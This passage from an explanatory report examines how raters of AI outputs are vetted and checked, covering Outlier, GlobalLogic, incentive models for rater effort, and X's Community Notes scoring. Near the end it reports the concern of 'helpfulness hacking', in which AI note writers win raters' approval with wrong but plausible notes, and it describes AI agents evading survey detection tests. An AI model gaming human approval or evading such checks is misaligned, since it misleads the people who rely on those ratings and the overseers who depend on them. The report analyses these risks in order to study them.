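Masters did well on the easy task but worst on the hard one, where always choosing the most common label would have been right 43% of the time. Workers who had passed the hard test did best on both tasks. Morinaga and colleagues suspect that the test measured diligence as much as knowledge of cattle, since workers who passed it also did best on a different task. The differences were statistically significant, but the significance calculation was based on the number of pictures, not the number of workers. Most of the groups had between 16 and 26 workers, so a few weak Masters could have lowered their group's result.

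Setting a test of this sort for difficult AI outputs usually means paying experts. AI companies had moved towards using experts before Mechanical Turk closed. The Decoder's *Amazon sunsets Mechanical Turk, the original "Artificial Artificial Intelligence"* reports that they now tend to rely on specialised vendors such as Scale AI and Surge AI, which employ vetted experts, and that crowd workers' use of chatbots had made Mechanical Turk less valuable as a source of human judgment.

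## Paid raters who judge chatbot answers

Scale AI and its competitors supply AI companies with people who compare, grade and rewrite chatbot answers. In a typical task, a rater reads a user's question and two answers, then picks the better one. AI companies collect millions of these choices and use them to train their chatbots to give the kinds of answers people prefer. Two careful raters can prefer different answers, so a data company often has no correct answer to check a rater's choice against.

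### From admission to promotion on Outlier

Scale AI recruits raters through Outlier, a platform it launched in 2023 that has since given work to hundreds of thousands of people. The company has published a fair amount about how Outlier checks its workers, but it wrote this material to attract customers and workers and included few figures.

New workers prove their identity and then have to qualify for individual projects. Some projects require no degree, while others require a bachelor's, a master's or a PhD, according to Outlier's *Frequently asked questions*. Outlier's *Community Guidelines* require workers to take any certification or qualification tests a project has, without help from other people or software. Since April 2025, workers have been able to start some skill screenings themselves to gain access to more projects, according to Scale AI's *Outlier Updates to Empower Contributors*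 (2025).

According to what appears to be a copy of Outlier's *Contributor Facing FAQs* on a demonstration website, Outlier scores assessments automatically, does not tell workers where they fell short and allows no retakes. The ban on retakes stops weak candidates from retrying until they pass by luck, but it also shuts out good candidates who had one bad day. Without feedback, candidates who misunderstood an instruction never find out.

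Scale AI's *How We Engineer World-Class Data at Scale* (2026) describes a model that matches workers to projects using their background, skills and earlier work on Outlier. Someone with a computer science degree might start by evaluating simple code and move on to harder projects after doing well. This works much like a quality tier, although workers see different projects on offer and not necessarily a rank.

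After a worker rates an answer, another person or an AI reviews the rating. In 2025, Scale AI described a "peer-to-peer reviewing process" in which workers received feedback from other workers. By June 2026, AI did much of the checking. In Scale AI's Archie system, AI agents compare each rating with the project's rules, while human experts handle unusual cases and set the standards. Scale AI requires Archie to match expert reviewers before it goes into use, but gives no figure for how close the match must be. Even with a close overall match, the AI reviewer could make the same mistake as the chatbot and mark down the rater who spotted it.

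Other software checks the workers themselves by estimating whether a chatbot wrote their responses, looking for signs of low effort, and filtering out gibberish. Workers who break the rules can lose access to tasks or to their account. Those who do consistently good work can join the Oracle programme, which Scale AI says brings priority projects and better support. The company does not say that an Oracle's judgment overrides anyone else's, so the programme appears to be a reward for a good reputation rather than a higher level of review.

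Scale AI also reports that the AI labs it works with accept 97% of its data on the first pass. Like the approval rates on Mechanical Turk, this figure means little unless readers know how carefully customers check the work, and Scale AI does not explain that.

### Generalists and super raters at GlobalLogic

GlobalLogic, a Hitachi subsidiary, supplied Google with raters in the United States. *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union* (Fraizer, 2025) describes the work of Ricardo Levario, who graded and rewrote AI responses and drafted detailed instructions for training Google's products. Google, however, told the Guardian that ratings help measure how well its systems work but do not directly affect its models, in a statement quoted in Tangermann's *It Turns Out That Google's AI Is Being Trained by an Army*.

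The raters belonged to two tiers. Generalists started at $16 an hour. "Super raters", who usually had a master's or doctorate, earned $20 or more for the same kind of work, according to Fraizer. GlobalLogic therefore seems to have based the upper tier on qualifications. Whether super raters judged chatbot answers better than generalists is unknown.

A degree is most likely to help raters when their tasks match it, but the tasks at GlobalLogic often did not. According to Tangermann's summary of the Guardian's reporting, raters with no special expertise had to check answers about architecture, astrophysics and medicine. One was told to work faster while editing answers about chemotherapy for bladder cancer.

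Workers' own descriptions of their expertise are even less reliable. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) tested whether people could tell if "they" referred to one person or several, and had to disregard 23 of its 41 crowd workers. Local annotators were right 80.8% of the time and did better than the crowd workers who called themselves experts in English.

Levario became one of GlobalLogic's first 25 super raters in May 2023. By that summer the company was hiring up to 20 people a week, and it later turned to staffing agencies. It eventually hired as many as 2,000 super raters, according to Wired's reporting, summarised by Goreja (2025) in *Over 200 Google AI raters laid off*. Workers told The Christian Science Monitor that some 90 outside contractors helped with recruitment (*These English PhDs helped train Google's AI bot*). A recruiter for one contractor promised a reporter a job with Google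 and pressed the reporter to start within the week.

This growth split the upper tier by pay. Goreja reports that super raters on GlobalLogic's own payroll earned $28 to $32 an hour, while those hired through agencies earned $18 to $22 for the same work. An agency super rater with a doctorate could therefore earn about as much as a generalist. Promotion did not reliably bring a raise either. Levario got a small one, but 70% of the other promoted workers got none, according to Fraizer.

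Some raters also worked too fast to review anything closely. Mariangela Mihai, an anthropologist who worked on Google's chatbot Gemini, told The Christian Science Monitor that her team of four got through 12,000 queries in four days. If the four shared the work equally over eight-hour days, each had about 38 seconds per query, so little time that a doctorate would be little help in checking a factual claim.

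Fraizer reports that GlobalLogic expected its content moderators to be 97% accurate. It is unclear how the company established the right answers. If only 3% of items broke the rules, a moderator who approved every item would meet the standard.

### Disagreements and appeals

At GlobalLogic, people with more authority, but not necessarily more knowledge of the subject, settled disagreements over sensitive answers. Allison Harbin, who has a PhD in English and worked on Gemini, told The Christian Science Monitor that the people with the final say on the chatbot's ethics were not ethicists. They also settled her colleagues' disputes about how Gemini should answer questions such as why Asia's ageing population is a bad thing. This is one former worker's account, and GlobalLogic's executives did not respond to the newspaper's interview request.

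Raters can disagree even when nobody has been careless. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports that 165 American crowd workers, labelling texts from earlier research, disagreed more on texts that had also divided other people or AI systems. Someone in authority can make raters apply the same rule to an ambiguous answer, but the rule may only reflect that person's preference.

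Raters at GlobalLogic also had reasons not to argue. In early 2025, the company banned the use of its social channels during working hours after union members used them to send colleagues a survey about pay and conditions. According to Fraizer, it later forbade content moderators from asking each other too many questions. Keeping raters apart makes them less likely to copy each other's mistakes, but it also makes unclear guidelines harder to learn to apply. A rater who fears being fired may also accept a ruling they think is wrong, though nobody outside the company knows how often that changed a rating.

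Workers have few ways to challenge a judgment of their own work. In 2025, Scale AI tested a feature on Outlier that let them ask for more context on a reviewer's feedback, with no promise that a wrong grade would be corrected. Workers who lose their account can apparently appeal by email. A form titled *Reddit Escalations* tells them to contact Outlier's support team, wait four days and then submit their ticket number to escalate the case. HumanSignal, another company that uses contractors for data work, has a broader procedure. Its *Removal, disputes & appeals* offers a formal appeal against quality decisions, rejected tasks and actions against an account.

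Workers cannot easily argue an appeal without knowing the reason for the decision. According to the apparent copy of Outlier's FAQs, the company does not tell workers why it has removed them from a project. It lists possible reasons unrelated to the quality of their work, such as the project running out of tasks. Goreja reports that when GlobalLogic dismissed Andrew Lauzon in August 2025, he asked why and was told only that the project was in "ramp-down". He was one of more than 200 contractors who lost their jobs, many of whom suspected retaliation for raising concerns about pay and conditions. Google replied that GlobalLogic and its subcontractors, as the employers, were responsible for working conditions.

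Levario and another super rater, Michael Bailey, lost their jobs during the union campaign and filed complaints with the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that decides whether companies have broken labour law. The board had too few members to rule on the complaints at the time, and it does not assess whether raters judged answers correctly.

### Spam and traded accounts

Scale AI's "Bulba Experts" programme was meant to supply Google with raters who were experts in their fields. Workers flooded it with spam between March 2023 and April 2024, including gibberish, false information and explanations written by ChatGPT, according to internal documents obtained by the magazine Inc. and summarised in Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*. A former manager on Remotasks, another Scale AI platform, said that clients asked for people with particular degrees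 but that nobody checked whether workers had them. The department that assigned workers once sent the manager's team 800 spammers. Some spammers whom Scale AI caught came back by disguising their location.

Scale AI replied that the story was full of inaccuracies and that it had "clear safeguards in place to detect and remove spam before anything goes to customers". That reply is about the data that reached Google, while the manager's complaint was mostly about who was admitted. Both could be partly right, since a company can admit unqualified people and still remove much of their bad work. But filters are better at catching gibberish than plausible judgments by people who don't know the subject, and admission tests and verified degrees matter most for that second kind of error.

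Scale AI's remedies were crude. In memos, the company told staff to reject or remove workers from certain countries, including Egypt, Kenya, Pakistan and Venezuela. It also advised supervisors to run submissions through ZeroGPT, which tries to detect AI-written text. Banning a whole country removes honest raters along with spammers and gives both a reason to lie about where they are.

An underground trade in accounts helps them do so. For AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers*, the journalists Michael Bird and Nathan Schepers posed as buyers and sellers in Facebook and WhatsApp groups. A man with a Kenyan phone number, who said he obtained ten false accounts a day, wanted to open an Outlier account in the name of a Spaniard they had invented. They broke off contact when Outlier asked for a photo of the Spaniard's identity document. Other people offered to do the work on a European's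 account for a share of the pay. One said the Canadian owner of an account he had used let him keep 50%.

The journalists did not establish how many traded accounts are in use. They paid one seller $100 for an account, but he asked for another $50 instead of delivering it. Much of their other evidence comes from people who were trying to sell something. But people had already bought and sold Mechanical Turk worker IDs on Facebook, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*.

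Outlier would not tell AlgorithmWatch whether it could be sure that the people who signed up were doing the work. It said every worker must pass an identity check, and that it investigates suspicious accounts and deactivates them where necessary. It does appear to block accounts. One man complained to the journalists that Outlier had blocked 40 of his, and an American who works for the platform said it had begun banning many more people.

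Account trading undermines certification, tiers and reputation scores because all three are attached to the account. If a physicist passes the admission test and builds a good record, anyone who buys the account gets the test result and the record. The buyer may still be a good rater. Wage differences drive much of the trade, and some of the Kenyans the journalists met claimed long experience and skill in mathematics. But the company no longer knows whether it has tested the person doing the work, and any judgment that depends on living in Spain or being a native Spanish speaker may be worthless.

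### Paying for care that nobody can see

Even when a company knows who its raters are, it cannot see how carefully they read. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) and *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) treat this as a principal-agent problem, in which one side pays for effort that only the other side can observe. The two papers share some authors.

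Both papers use a simple model of a rater. Some of the time the rater considers the two answers properly, and the rest of the time they pick one at random. Call the share of careful choices η, and suppose that a proportion *p* of careful people would prefer answer A. The chance that the rater picks A is then

½ + η(*p* − ½)

If everyone who reads the answers prefers answer A, a rater who reads carefully 80% of the time and guesses otherwise picks A 90% of the time, while one who always guesses picks it 50% of the time. If careful readers are evenly split, both raters pick A half the time, so the company can't judge their effort from their choices. If 60% of careful readers prefer A, the first rater picks it 58% of the time and the second still picks it 50% of the time. The company would then need well over 25 times as many items to tell the two raters apart as reliably as it could when all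 careful readers agree.

A good known-answer item has an answer that nearly all careful people agree on. It should also look like ordinary work, or raters will recognise it and take care only on items like it. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* recommends using between a few dozen and a hundred such items. To find them, the researchers used a reward model, an AI system that predicts which of two answers people will prefer, and picked the comparisons with the most certain predictions. In most of the six datasets, the most certain tenth of predictions matched the human choice more than 90% of the time. Experts can then remove any unsuitable items.

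The drawback is that this method selects easy comparisons, which reveal little about how well a rater judges difficult ones.

The researchers tested their items on 90 people recruited through Prolific, a platform that supplies participants for studies. Some of the checks were comparisons chosen by the reward model, and others were ordinary attention checks, such as an instruction to select the first option. People who got all the checks right were also more accurate on the other comparisons, and the difference was larger for the checks chosen by the reward model. This suggests that realistic items are better at identifying good raters. It does not show that the items made anyone work harder, because people who judge one set of comparisons well will probably judge a similar set well.

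Liu and colleagues also consider how to check raters when there is no known answer. A company can have an expert judge the same comparison and see whether the rater agrees, but this penalises people who honestly prefer the other answer. It can instead check whether the rater is consistent, for example by showing them the same comparison twice. Someone who chooses at random will match their first choice only half the time, whereas a careful person with an unusual preference will usually repeat it. However, this check misses raters who always pick the longer answer without reading either one, because they are consistent too.

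Both papers then examine how the company should use the results to set pay. One common arrangement is a base wage plus a bonus for raters who pass a test of checked items. If raters always worked with the same care, a longer test would quickly remove almost all uncertainty about who deserved the bonus. For example, if a good rater has a 5% chance of failing a 100-item test, and that chance shrinks exponentially with the length of the test, it falls to about six in a million with 400 items.

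Raters can respond to a longer test by taking less care. On a test of 100 items with a pass mark of 90%, a rater who gets 95% of items right passes about 99% of the time. If she relaxes and gets only 93% right, her chance of passing falls to 91%, which may be enough to keep her careful. On a test of 1,000 items with the same pass mark, she can slip to 92% and still pass about 99% of the time. Because the longer test measures her accuracy more precisely, she can more safely stay just above the pass mark.

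To keep a rater at 95%, the company has to move the pass mark closer to 95%. She will then sometimes miss the bonus through bad luck, even though she has done what the company wanted. People dislike this risk, so the company has to pay them more to accept it. The model depends on that dislike, because if raters did not mind risk, the company could in theory check a single item and attach a large enough reward to it.

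*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* proves that, with *n* checked items, the variance in whether the rater gets the bonus falls only in proportion to 1/√(*n* log *n*), and that no choice of pass mark and bonus can improve on that rate in general. The company's loss, compared with an ideal world in which it could see the rater's effort, shrinks at the same rate, so going from 100 items to 400 cuts the loss by a little more than half. The formula describes the cost of motivating raters, not how quickly a longer test improves the company's measurement of their accuracy.

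Liu and colleagues show that raising pay steadily with the measured quality of a rater's work does better in the long run than basing pay on a pass mark. Under the steadily rising scheme, the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of items, so four times as many items cut it to a quarter. Raters have no pass mark to stay just above, and every improvement earns them something. More informative items help under both schemes. When pay rises steadily, doubling what each item reveals about a rater's effort reduces the loss as much as doubling the number of items.

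This advantage depends on raters being able to adjust their effort by small amounts. In an earlier analysis, Frick and colleagues (2023) assumed that raters choose among a few fixed levels of effort, such as working properly or not at all. Bonuses do very well in that case, because a rater cannot relax just a little. Small adjustments seem more realistic for people who make hundreds of choices a day. But the formulas do not show which scheme is cheaper with 30 or 50 items, and the experiment on Prolific compared types of item, not payment schemes.

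### When AI can pass the test

Attention checks are useful only if whoever passes them is a person who was paying attention. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built an AI system that answered surveys on its own and passed 99.8% of 6,000 standard attention checks. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) responded that such warnings overstate the danger. One of these researchers works for Prolific, and another used to advise it.

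Westwood showed what AI can do but did not measure how often people use it this way. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) tried to measure that in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. They tried twelve detection tests on AI agents and on 211 people who took the survey in person, and kept the five that caught many agents but almost no humans. Of the in-person group, 2.4% failed at least one of the five. They then surveyed users of seven online platforms. The failure rate was 6% on Prolific, not significantly different from the in-person rate, and 41% among Mechanical Turk workers. Some of those who failed may have been people who looked up or pasted in answers.

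Prolific's own researchers reported an even better result for their detection software, which recognised all 125 surveys completed by AI and flagged none of the 124 completed by people, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*. The independent study also suggests that Prolific has kept most AI agents out. Platforms evidently differ a great deal, so it matters how they admit and monitor their workers.

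One of the AI agents in the independent study escaped detection completely. Its designer knew exactly what the tests were and could practise on them. The researchers were not very worried, because each survey took the agent 22.5 minutes and cost $6.23, while participants earned $1. Rating chatbot answers pays much better. GlobalLogic's own super raters earned $28 to $32 an hour, while the agent cost about $17 an hour to run. If an agent cost about as much to run on rating work, using one to cheat could be profitable.

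The tests in that study may miss people who do part of the work themselves and leave the rest to a chatbot. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a pilot study on Prolific in which 45% of participants tried to copy or paste on a page with an open-ended question, though not all of them were necessarily using AI.

Researchers who suspect AI use often have little evidence. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers, mostly in language technology, nine of whom admitted to using AI to fill out parts of the survey. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowd workers, 58 had done so to evaluate the output of AI systems, and 44 had noticed AI-written answers. Among those 44, the most common clues were a style that sounded like AI and suspiciously fast work. Based on such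 clues, 39% of them rejected submissions and 39% blocked workers. Some of those workers may have been innocent, since a fluent writer can sound like a chatbot.

Choosing between two chatbot answers leaves even fewer clues of AI use than writing does, because the worker may submit only a click. Known-answer items do not help much either. If a reward model can select them by predicting what people will prefer, a good chatbot can probably answer them. An AI system could earn a better reputation score than an honest rater. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* reports that AI systems agreed with the original human labels about as well as people did, while crowd workers agreed with those labels consistently less.

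Companies pay raters to catch what AI systems get wrong, and a rater who passes the work to a chatbot will tend to miss the mistakes that chatbots share. A company that only wanted consistent labels might not mind, but it could get them more cheaply by using the AI system directly. Scale AI screens for chatbot use by checking both the text that workers submit and how they behave on the platform. In a study of seven survey platforms, the most effective test was based on how people typed. That test would probably work less well for raters who pick the better of two answers, because the task requires almost no typing.

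## Raters of AI-written notes on X's Community Notes

Community Notes is a feature of the social network X, formerly Twitter, that attaches short corrections, called notes, to misleading posts. Volunteers write the notes, and other volunteers rate them. Twitter launched the feature as Birdwatch in January 2021. In September 2025 AI accounts began writing notes too, so the volunteers now review AI outputs. Outsiders can study X's reputation rules because it releases the ratings and the scoring code, while companies that employ paid raters publish little about how they check their raters.

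To join Community Notes, people must have used X for at least six months, have a verified phone number and have a clean record, according to Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues (2026) in *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X*. A contributor who finds a post misleading can propose a note, usually with a link to a source. Others rate it Helpful, Somewhat Helpful or Not Helpful. A formula, rather than an editor or panel, settles disagreements between raters, and X shows the note under the post only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Some other notes are marked Not Helpful, but most never get a verdict and keep the status Needs More Ratings.

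### How the formula scores a note

In a simple vote, the larger political camp would decide which notes appear. X's formula is meant to prevent this. As Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Auditing the Auditors*, it counts Helpful as 1, Somewhat Helpful as 0.5 and Not Helpful as 0, and predicts each rating as

predicted rating = μ + *h* + *i* + (*f* × *g*)

Here μ is an overall average, *h* is how lenient the rater generally is, and *i* is how helpful people in general find the note. The viewpoints of the rater and the note are *f* and *g*, and their product is positive if both lean the same way and negative if they lean in opposite directions. The software chooses the values that bring the predictions closest to the actual ratings. It infers viewpoints from who agrees with whom, without any labels for who is on which side. Li and Bakker (2026) report in *AI Fact-Checking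 in the Wild* that, in practice, negative values of *f* go with left-leaning raters and positive values with right-leaning ones.

The note's score is *i*. In the version that Alimohammadi and colleagues describe, X shows notes that score at least 0.40 and labels those below −0.05 Not Helpful. X often changes the details.

Suppose 80 left-leaning raters (*f* = −1) and 20 right-leaning raters (*f* = 1) rate two notes. The raters are equally lenient (*h* = 0), μ is 0.30, and each rater chooses either Helpful or Not Helpful for each note.

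| | Left-leaning raters choosing Helpful | Right-leaning raters choosing Helpful | All raters choosing Helpful | Viewpoint *g* | Score *i* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 80 of 80 | 0 of 20 | 80% | −0.5 | 0.20 |
| Note B | 60 of 80 | 15 of 20 | 75% | 0 | 0.45 |

For Note A, the formula predicts 0.30 + 0.20 + 0.5 = 1 for left-leaning raters and 0.30 + 0.20 − 0.5 = 0 for right-leaning raters, which matches how they voted. It attributes most of the note's support to viewpoint, and the score of 0.20 is too low for X to show the note. Note B has fewer supporters, but its score is high enough to be shown. In this simple case, the score is the average of the two sides' approval rates minus 0.30, so the 20 right-leaning raters together count as much as the 80 left-leaning raters.

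The formula measures agreement, so an accurate note can fail because one side dislikes it. *AI Writers on Community Notes*, by the think tank R Street, explains that X also holds back notes whose early ratings split sharply along political lines, even if most are favourable. Mohammadi and colleagues cite a 2024 report by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, which found that X never showed 74% of accurate notes about that year's US presidential election. They also cite research that found contributors' judgments of posts often matched those of professional fact-checkers. Both findings can be true, since contributors may judge well and still fail to agree on the most political posts.

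### How contributors earn influence

New contributors can rate notes immediately but cannot write them until their Rating Impact, which starts at zero, reaches five. Twitter announced this rule in 2022, and Mohammadi and colleagues give the same threshold, citing documentation from 2025. Rating Impact rises when a contributor rates a note before its verdict and the rating matches that verdict, and it falls when the two conflict. The requirement works like a certification test, but it tests whether people can judge notes, which is a different skill from researching and writing them.

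A second score, Writing Impact, depends on how a contributor's own notes fare. Contributors lose the ability to write notes if at least three of their latest five end up rated Not Helpful, according to the documentation that Alimohammadi and colleagues consulted in August 2025. Contributors with a high Writing Impact get alerts when many users request a note on a post.

A separate score determines how much a contributor's ratings count. X's software scores notes in two rounds, and the second round leaves out raters with a poor record. Community Notes' *Contributor helpfulness scores*, in a version from about September 2024, defines the rater helpfulness score as

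(*s* − 10*h*) / *t*

where *t* is the number of valid ratings a contributor has made and *s* is the number of those that matched the final verdict. In this formula *h* no longer means leniency. It counts the notes that the contributor rated helpful although other raters overwhelmingly flagged them as harassment or abuse. A rating is valid if the contributor made it within 48 hours of the note's creation and before the note had a verdict, and if the note eventually got one. This stops people from raising their score by rating old notes whose verdict they already know.

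The cut-off was 0.66 in that version, and contributors also needed at least ten ratings. Suppose a contributor has made 20 valid ratings and 15 matched the verdict. Her score is 0.75, so her ratings count in the second round. If she has also rated one abusive note as helpful, her score drops to (15 − 10) / 20 = 0.25 and her ratings are excluded from that round. This is cruder than weighting each vote by the rater's accuracy, because a rater with a score of 0.67 has as much influence as one with a perfect score.

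The 2024 rules also excluded raters who wrote bad notes, even if they rated well. A contributor's share of Helpful notes had to be at least five times their share of Not Helpful ones, and their notes had to score at least 0.05 on average.

Developers must enrol AI accounts with X, and the notes these accounts submit in test mode are not public, according to X's developer documentation. The fact-checking journalist Alex Mahadevan has one such account, and writes in *Watching a bot attempt to fact-check* that its notes stay in test mode until it "earns in". Tech Edition (2025) reports that AI accounts can lose the ability to write if raters do not find their notes helpful.

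It is unclear how good an AI account has to be to gain admission, because R Street found that X had not published its criteria. R Street also found two approved accounts with poor records in March 2026. Of the notes that had reached a verdict, raters had found only 31.6% helpful for one account and 46.2% for the other. One account had written 101 notes and the other 217.

### Raters' verdicts on AI notes

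R Street analysed all 423,915 notes written between September 2025 and March 2026. Twenty-four AI accounts wrote 31,464 of them, or 7.4%. Their monthly output grew from 93 notes in September to 8,109 in February. By May, eight bots were writing half of all notes, according to an article by the journalist Alexios Mantzarlis that Li and Bakker cite. X has also tested a feature that lets contributors ask an AI system for a first draft, according to Engadget's *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft*.

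| | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Rated Helpful and shown | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| Rated Not Helpful | 2.3% | 4.1% |
| Share rated Helpful among notes with a verdict | 88.8% | 68.5% |
| Ratings used per Helpful note | 304 | 908 |

AI accounts wrote 13.9% of the notes that X showed, almost twice their share of the notes submitted. But the AI and human notes that R Street compared were on different posts. Human contributors can write about any post, while AI accounts could only write about posts that enough users had flagged as potentially misleading. Also, 17.6% of the human notes argued that a post was not misleading, which AI accounts could not do.

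Li and Bakker compared AI and human notes on the same posts. They built an AI writer using GPT-5-mini, which newer models have since surpassed. Between November 2025 and January 2026 it wrote 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts, and human contributors wrote 1,332 notes on 814 of these posts. This time the human notes did better, with 18.0% rated Helpful compared with 13.1% of the AI notes. The human success rate was twice the average in R Street's data, which suggests that the choice of posts explains much of R Street's gap.

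This comparison is also misleading because the AI notes usually came later. The AI writer had to wait for users to flag a post, and on posts with both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came first. Early notes get more exposure and therefore more ratings. The median human note had 51 ratings, and the median AI note had 22.

A note with few ratings gets a lower score than one with many, even if raters like both equally. The software pulls every score towards zero, most strongly when there are few ratings, to avoid reading too much into a handful of them. Suppose raters rate two notes 0.5 higher than the rest of the formula predicts. A note with *n* ratings then scores roughly 0.5 × *n* / (*n* + *k*), where *k* is the strength of the pull. If *k* is 10, a figure chosen only for illustration, the note with 51 ratings scores 0.42 and appears under the post, while the note with 22 ratings scores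 0.34 and doesn't appear.

Li and Bakker tried several ways around this problem:

- Looking at individual ratings instead of verdicts, they found that raters of every political leaning preferred the AI notes. Among neutral raters, the average AI note got 89.6% Helpful ratings and the average human note 76.8%. The gap was smallest among right-leaning raters, at 73.1% and 67.5%.
- They recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. AI notes averaged 0.21 and human notes 0.18, a small but statistically significant difference.
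- Among notes written within an hour of each other on the same post, 21.6% of the AI notes and 22.8% of the human ones became Helpful. With only 405 notes, the difference was not significant.
- When the same person rated an AI note and a human note on the same post, they gave both the same rating 71% of the time. In the remaining cases, they preferred the AI note 54% of the time.

Raters therefore seem to like these AI notes at least as much as human ones, and probably a little more. The study does not support a twofold advantage. It tested only one AI writer, and others may be better or worse.

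Raters' most common complaint about AI notes was that the post did not need one. In R Street's data, raters gave this reason for 50.6% of the Not Helpful ratings on AI notes and 42.4% of those on human notes. Li and Bakker found a similar difference on matched posts. One AI account, for example, correctly identified the origin of a meme character in a post that was only a joke. Human reviewers catch unnecessary notes like this, which checking facts against sources would miss.

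Neither study established whether the notes were true. Both treat raters' approval as the measure of quality, and an AI system can learn to win approval without being right. Li, De and colleagues (2025), three of whom worked on Community Notes at X, call this "helpfulness hacking" in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*. They warn that AI systems might learn to write neutral-sounding, well-sourced notes that are wrong, and that raters will find such errors harder to spot as the systems improve. Li and Bakker found that their AI writer cited somewhat more reliable sources than human contributors did, but a note can still misrepresent a reliable source.

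AI accounts can also produce more notes than volunteers can rate. R Street counted 7,040 AI notes that had too few ratings for a verdict and estimated that 6,193 of them would become Helpful if enough people rated them. The estimate assumes neglected notes are as good as those that reached a verdict, which is doubtful if raters tend to skip weak or unnecessary notes. R Street suggests adding AI raters whose ratings count less than human ones. Li and colleagues want only humans to rate notes, with AI tools to help them check claims.

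R Street also proposes that raters first see notes by writers with good records, and states that X's queue does not use those records. That may be wrong, because a 2024 version of the Community Notes guide lists the author's record among the criteria for choosing which notes to show raters.

### Accuracy or conformity

There is much less evidence that X's reputation rules improve ratings than there is about AI notes. In December 2022 the company extended the Rating Impact requirement to existing contributors because it had "increased average note quality so much" among new ones, according to a statement quoted in BGR's *Twitter's Community Notes Feature Is Getting More Restrictive*. The statement included no figures and was about who may write notes, not the 0.66 cut-off for raters.

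Both scores reward contributors for matching the verdict, whether or not the verdict is right. If a rater always judges notes correctly, and the verdicts on the notes she rates are right 90% of the time, her rater helpfulness score is 0.90. A rater who ignores the facts but always guesses the verdict scores 1.00. The accurate rater easily passes the cut-off of 0.66. She would fall below it only if the verdicts were wrong on more than a third of the notes she rated, which could happen to a specialist in a subject that most contributors misunderstand.

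According to the Community Notes guide, the designers want to give more influence to people who can tell which notes will be helpful "to people from different points of view", and to make manipulation harder. Because a verdict of Helpful requires support from both sides, a contributor cannot reliably match it by voting with the larger camp. Contributors also have to rate a note before its verdict is known, so they can't copy the verdict.

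This answers the criticism that the scores reward siding with the majority, but contributors can still try to guess the verdict. The rules also encourage contributors to rate uncontroversial notes, which is the quicker way to reach a Rating Impact of five. Polarising notes seldom reach a verdict, and ratings without a verdict don't affect the score, so dissenting on one usually doesn't lower a contributor's score, but rating it honestly doesn't raise it either.

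Alimohammadi and colleagues looked for signs of conformity by comparing ratings before and after 1 October 2022, shortly after Twitter introduced Rating Impact. The share of raters on the minority side fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, and those who remained there moved closer to the middle. Among 1,202 people active in both periods, the correlation between sharing a note's viewpoint and rating it helpful fell from 0.79 to 0.53. Among raters on the minority side, the share of ratings that went to notes on controversial topics also fell by 7.5 percentage points relative to other raters.

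Other changes that autumn make it hard to isolate the effect of Rating Impact. At about the same time, Twitter relaxed its definition of a helpful note and began showing notes to all American users, Elon Musk bought the company, and the United States held midterm elections. Alimohammadi and colleagues found that existing contributors moved further towards the majority than newcomers did, but newcomers were also subject to Rating Impact, so the comparison does not show what would have happened without it.

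The weaker link between viewpoint and ratings could be an improvement. The correlation would fall if contributors stopped favouring notes that support their own side and started checking the sources, but it would also fall if they were conforming. Researchers would need to know which notes were accurate to tell these explanations apart. The move away from controversial topics is harder to explain as an improvement, and is what one would expect from the incentives.

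Alimohammadi and colleagues also built a mathematical model of the harm that conformity could do. In it, a contributor reports a mixture of their own opinion *r* and the verdict they expect, *m*:

report = ρ*r* + (1 − ρ)*m*

The weight ρ is 1 for someone who is completely honest, and it may be lower for controversial notes. If a contributor privately values a note at 0.9, expects a verdict of 0.2 and has a ρ of 0.6, they report 0.62. The researchers prove that when everyone is honest, the formula's estimate of a note's helpfulness approaches the true value as the numbers of raters and notes grow. When people shift their reports toward the verdict they expect, the estimate stays wrong for at least some notes, however many ratings come in. Some people with minority views also appear to belong to the majority. The proof assumes that contributors conform, so it is not evidence that they do.

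They propose rewarding raters for being predictable instead of for agreeing with the verdict. The software would first fit the usual formula, then measure how far each contributor's ratings typically fall from its predictions, and give more weight to contributors with smaller deviations. If the variance of these deviations is 0.02 for one rater and 0.10 for another, the first gets five times the weight. A contributor who regularly disagrees with the majority can keep their influence, because the formula already allows for their viewpoint. When the researchers tried this on ratings from July 2023 to June 2024, the median error in predicting the following week's ratings fell by 28% and the mean error by just under 6%.

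Predicting ratings better does not necessarily mean identifying accurate notes better, because someone who supports every note that favours their party may be very predictable. The researchers also leave open whether contributors would rate more honestly under the new rule.

Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, tested the scoring algorithm on simulated raters and notes, so they knew which notes were helpful. According to Mohammadi and colleagues, they used more than 15,000 simulated datasets. The algorithm failed to show a substantial share of the helpful notes, especially when raters were polarised or favoured their own side. A coordinated minority could also keep chosen notes from appearing. This took between 5% and 20% of raters, depending on how polarised and biased the others were. The simulation doesn't establish whether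 such a group exists on X.

The 0.66 cut-off should catch people who consistently rate badly, but it is poorly suited to catching people who cheat occasionally. Suppose a saboteur makes 100 valid ratings. He rates 90 notes honestly and matches the verdict on 72 of them (80%). He votes against the other ten, which are helpful notes he wants to suppress. Even if all ten become Helpful, his score is 0.72 and his ratings still count. If he and his allies keep a note from reaching a verdict, his vote against it doesn't count towards his score. If they push it to Not Helpful, his score goes up.

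## Translators who correct machine translation

Many translation companies translate a text with software, then pay a translator to correct the result, which is called post-editing. Companies usually choose post-editors by their degrees and experience. Another translator may later grade the corrected text by counting the errors left in it.

### Light and full post-editing

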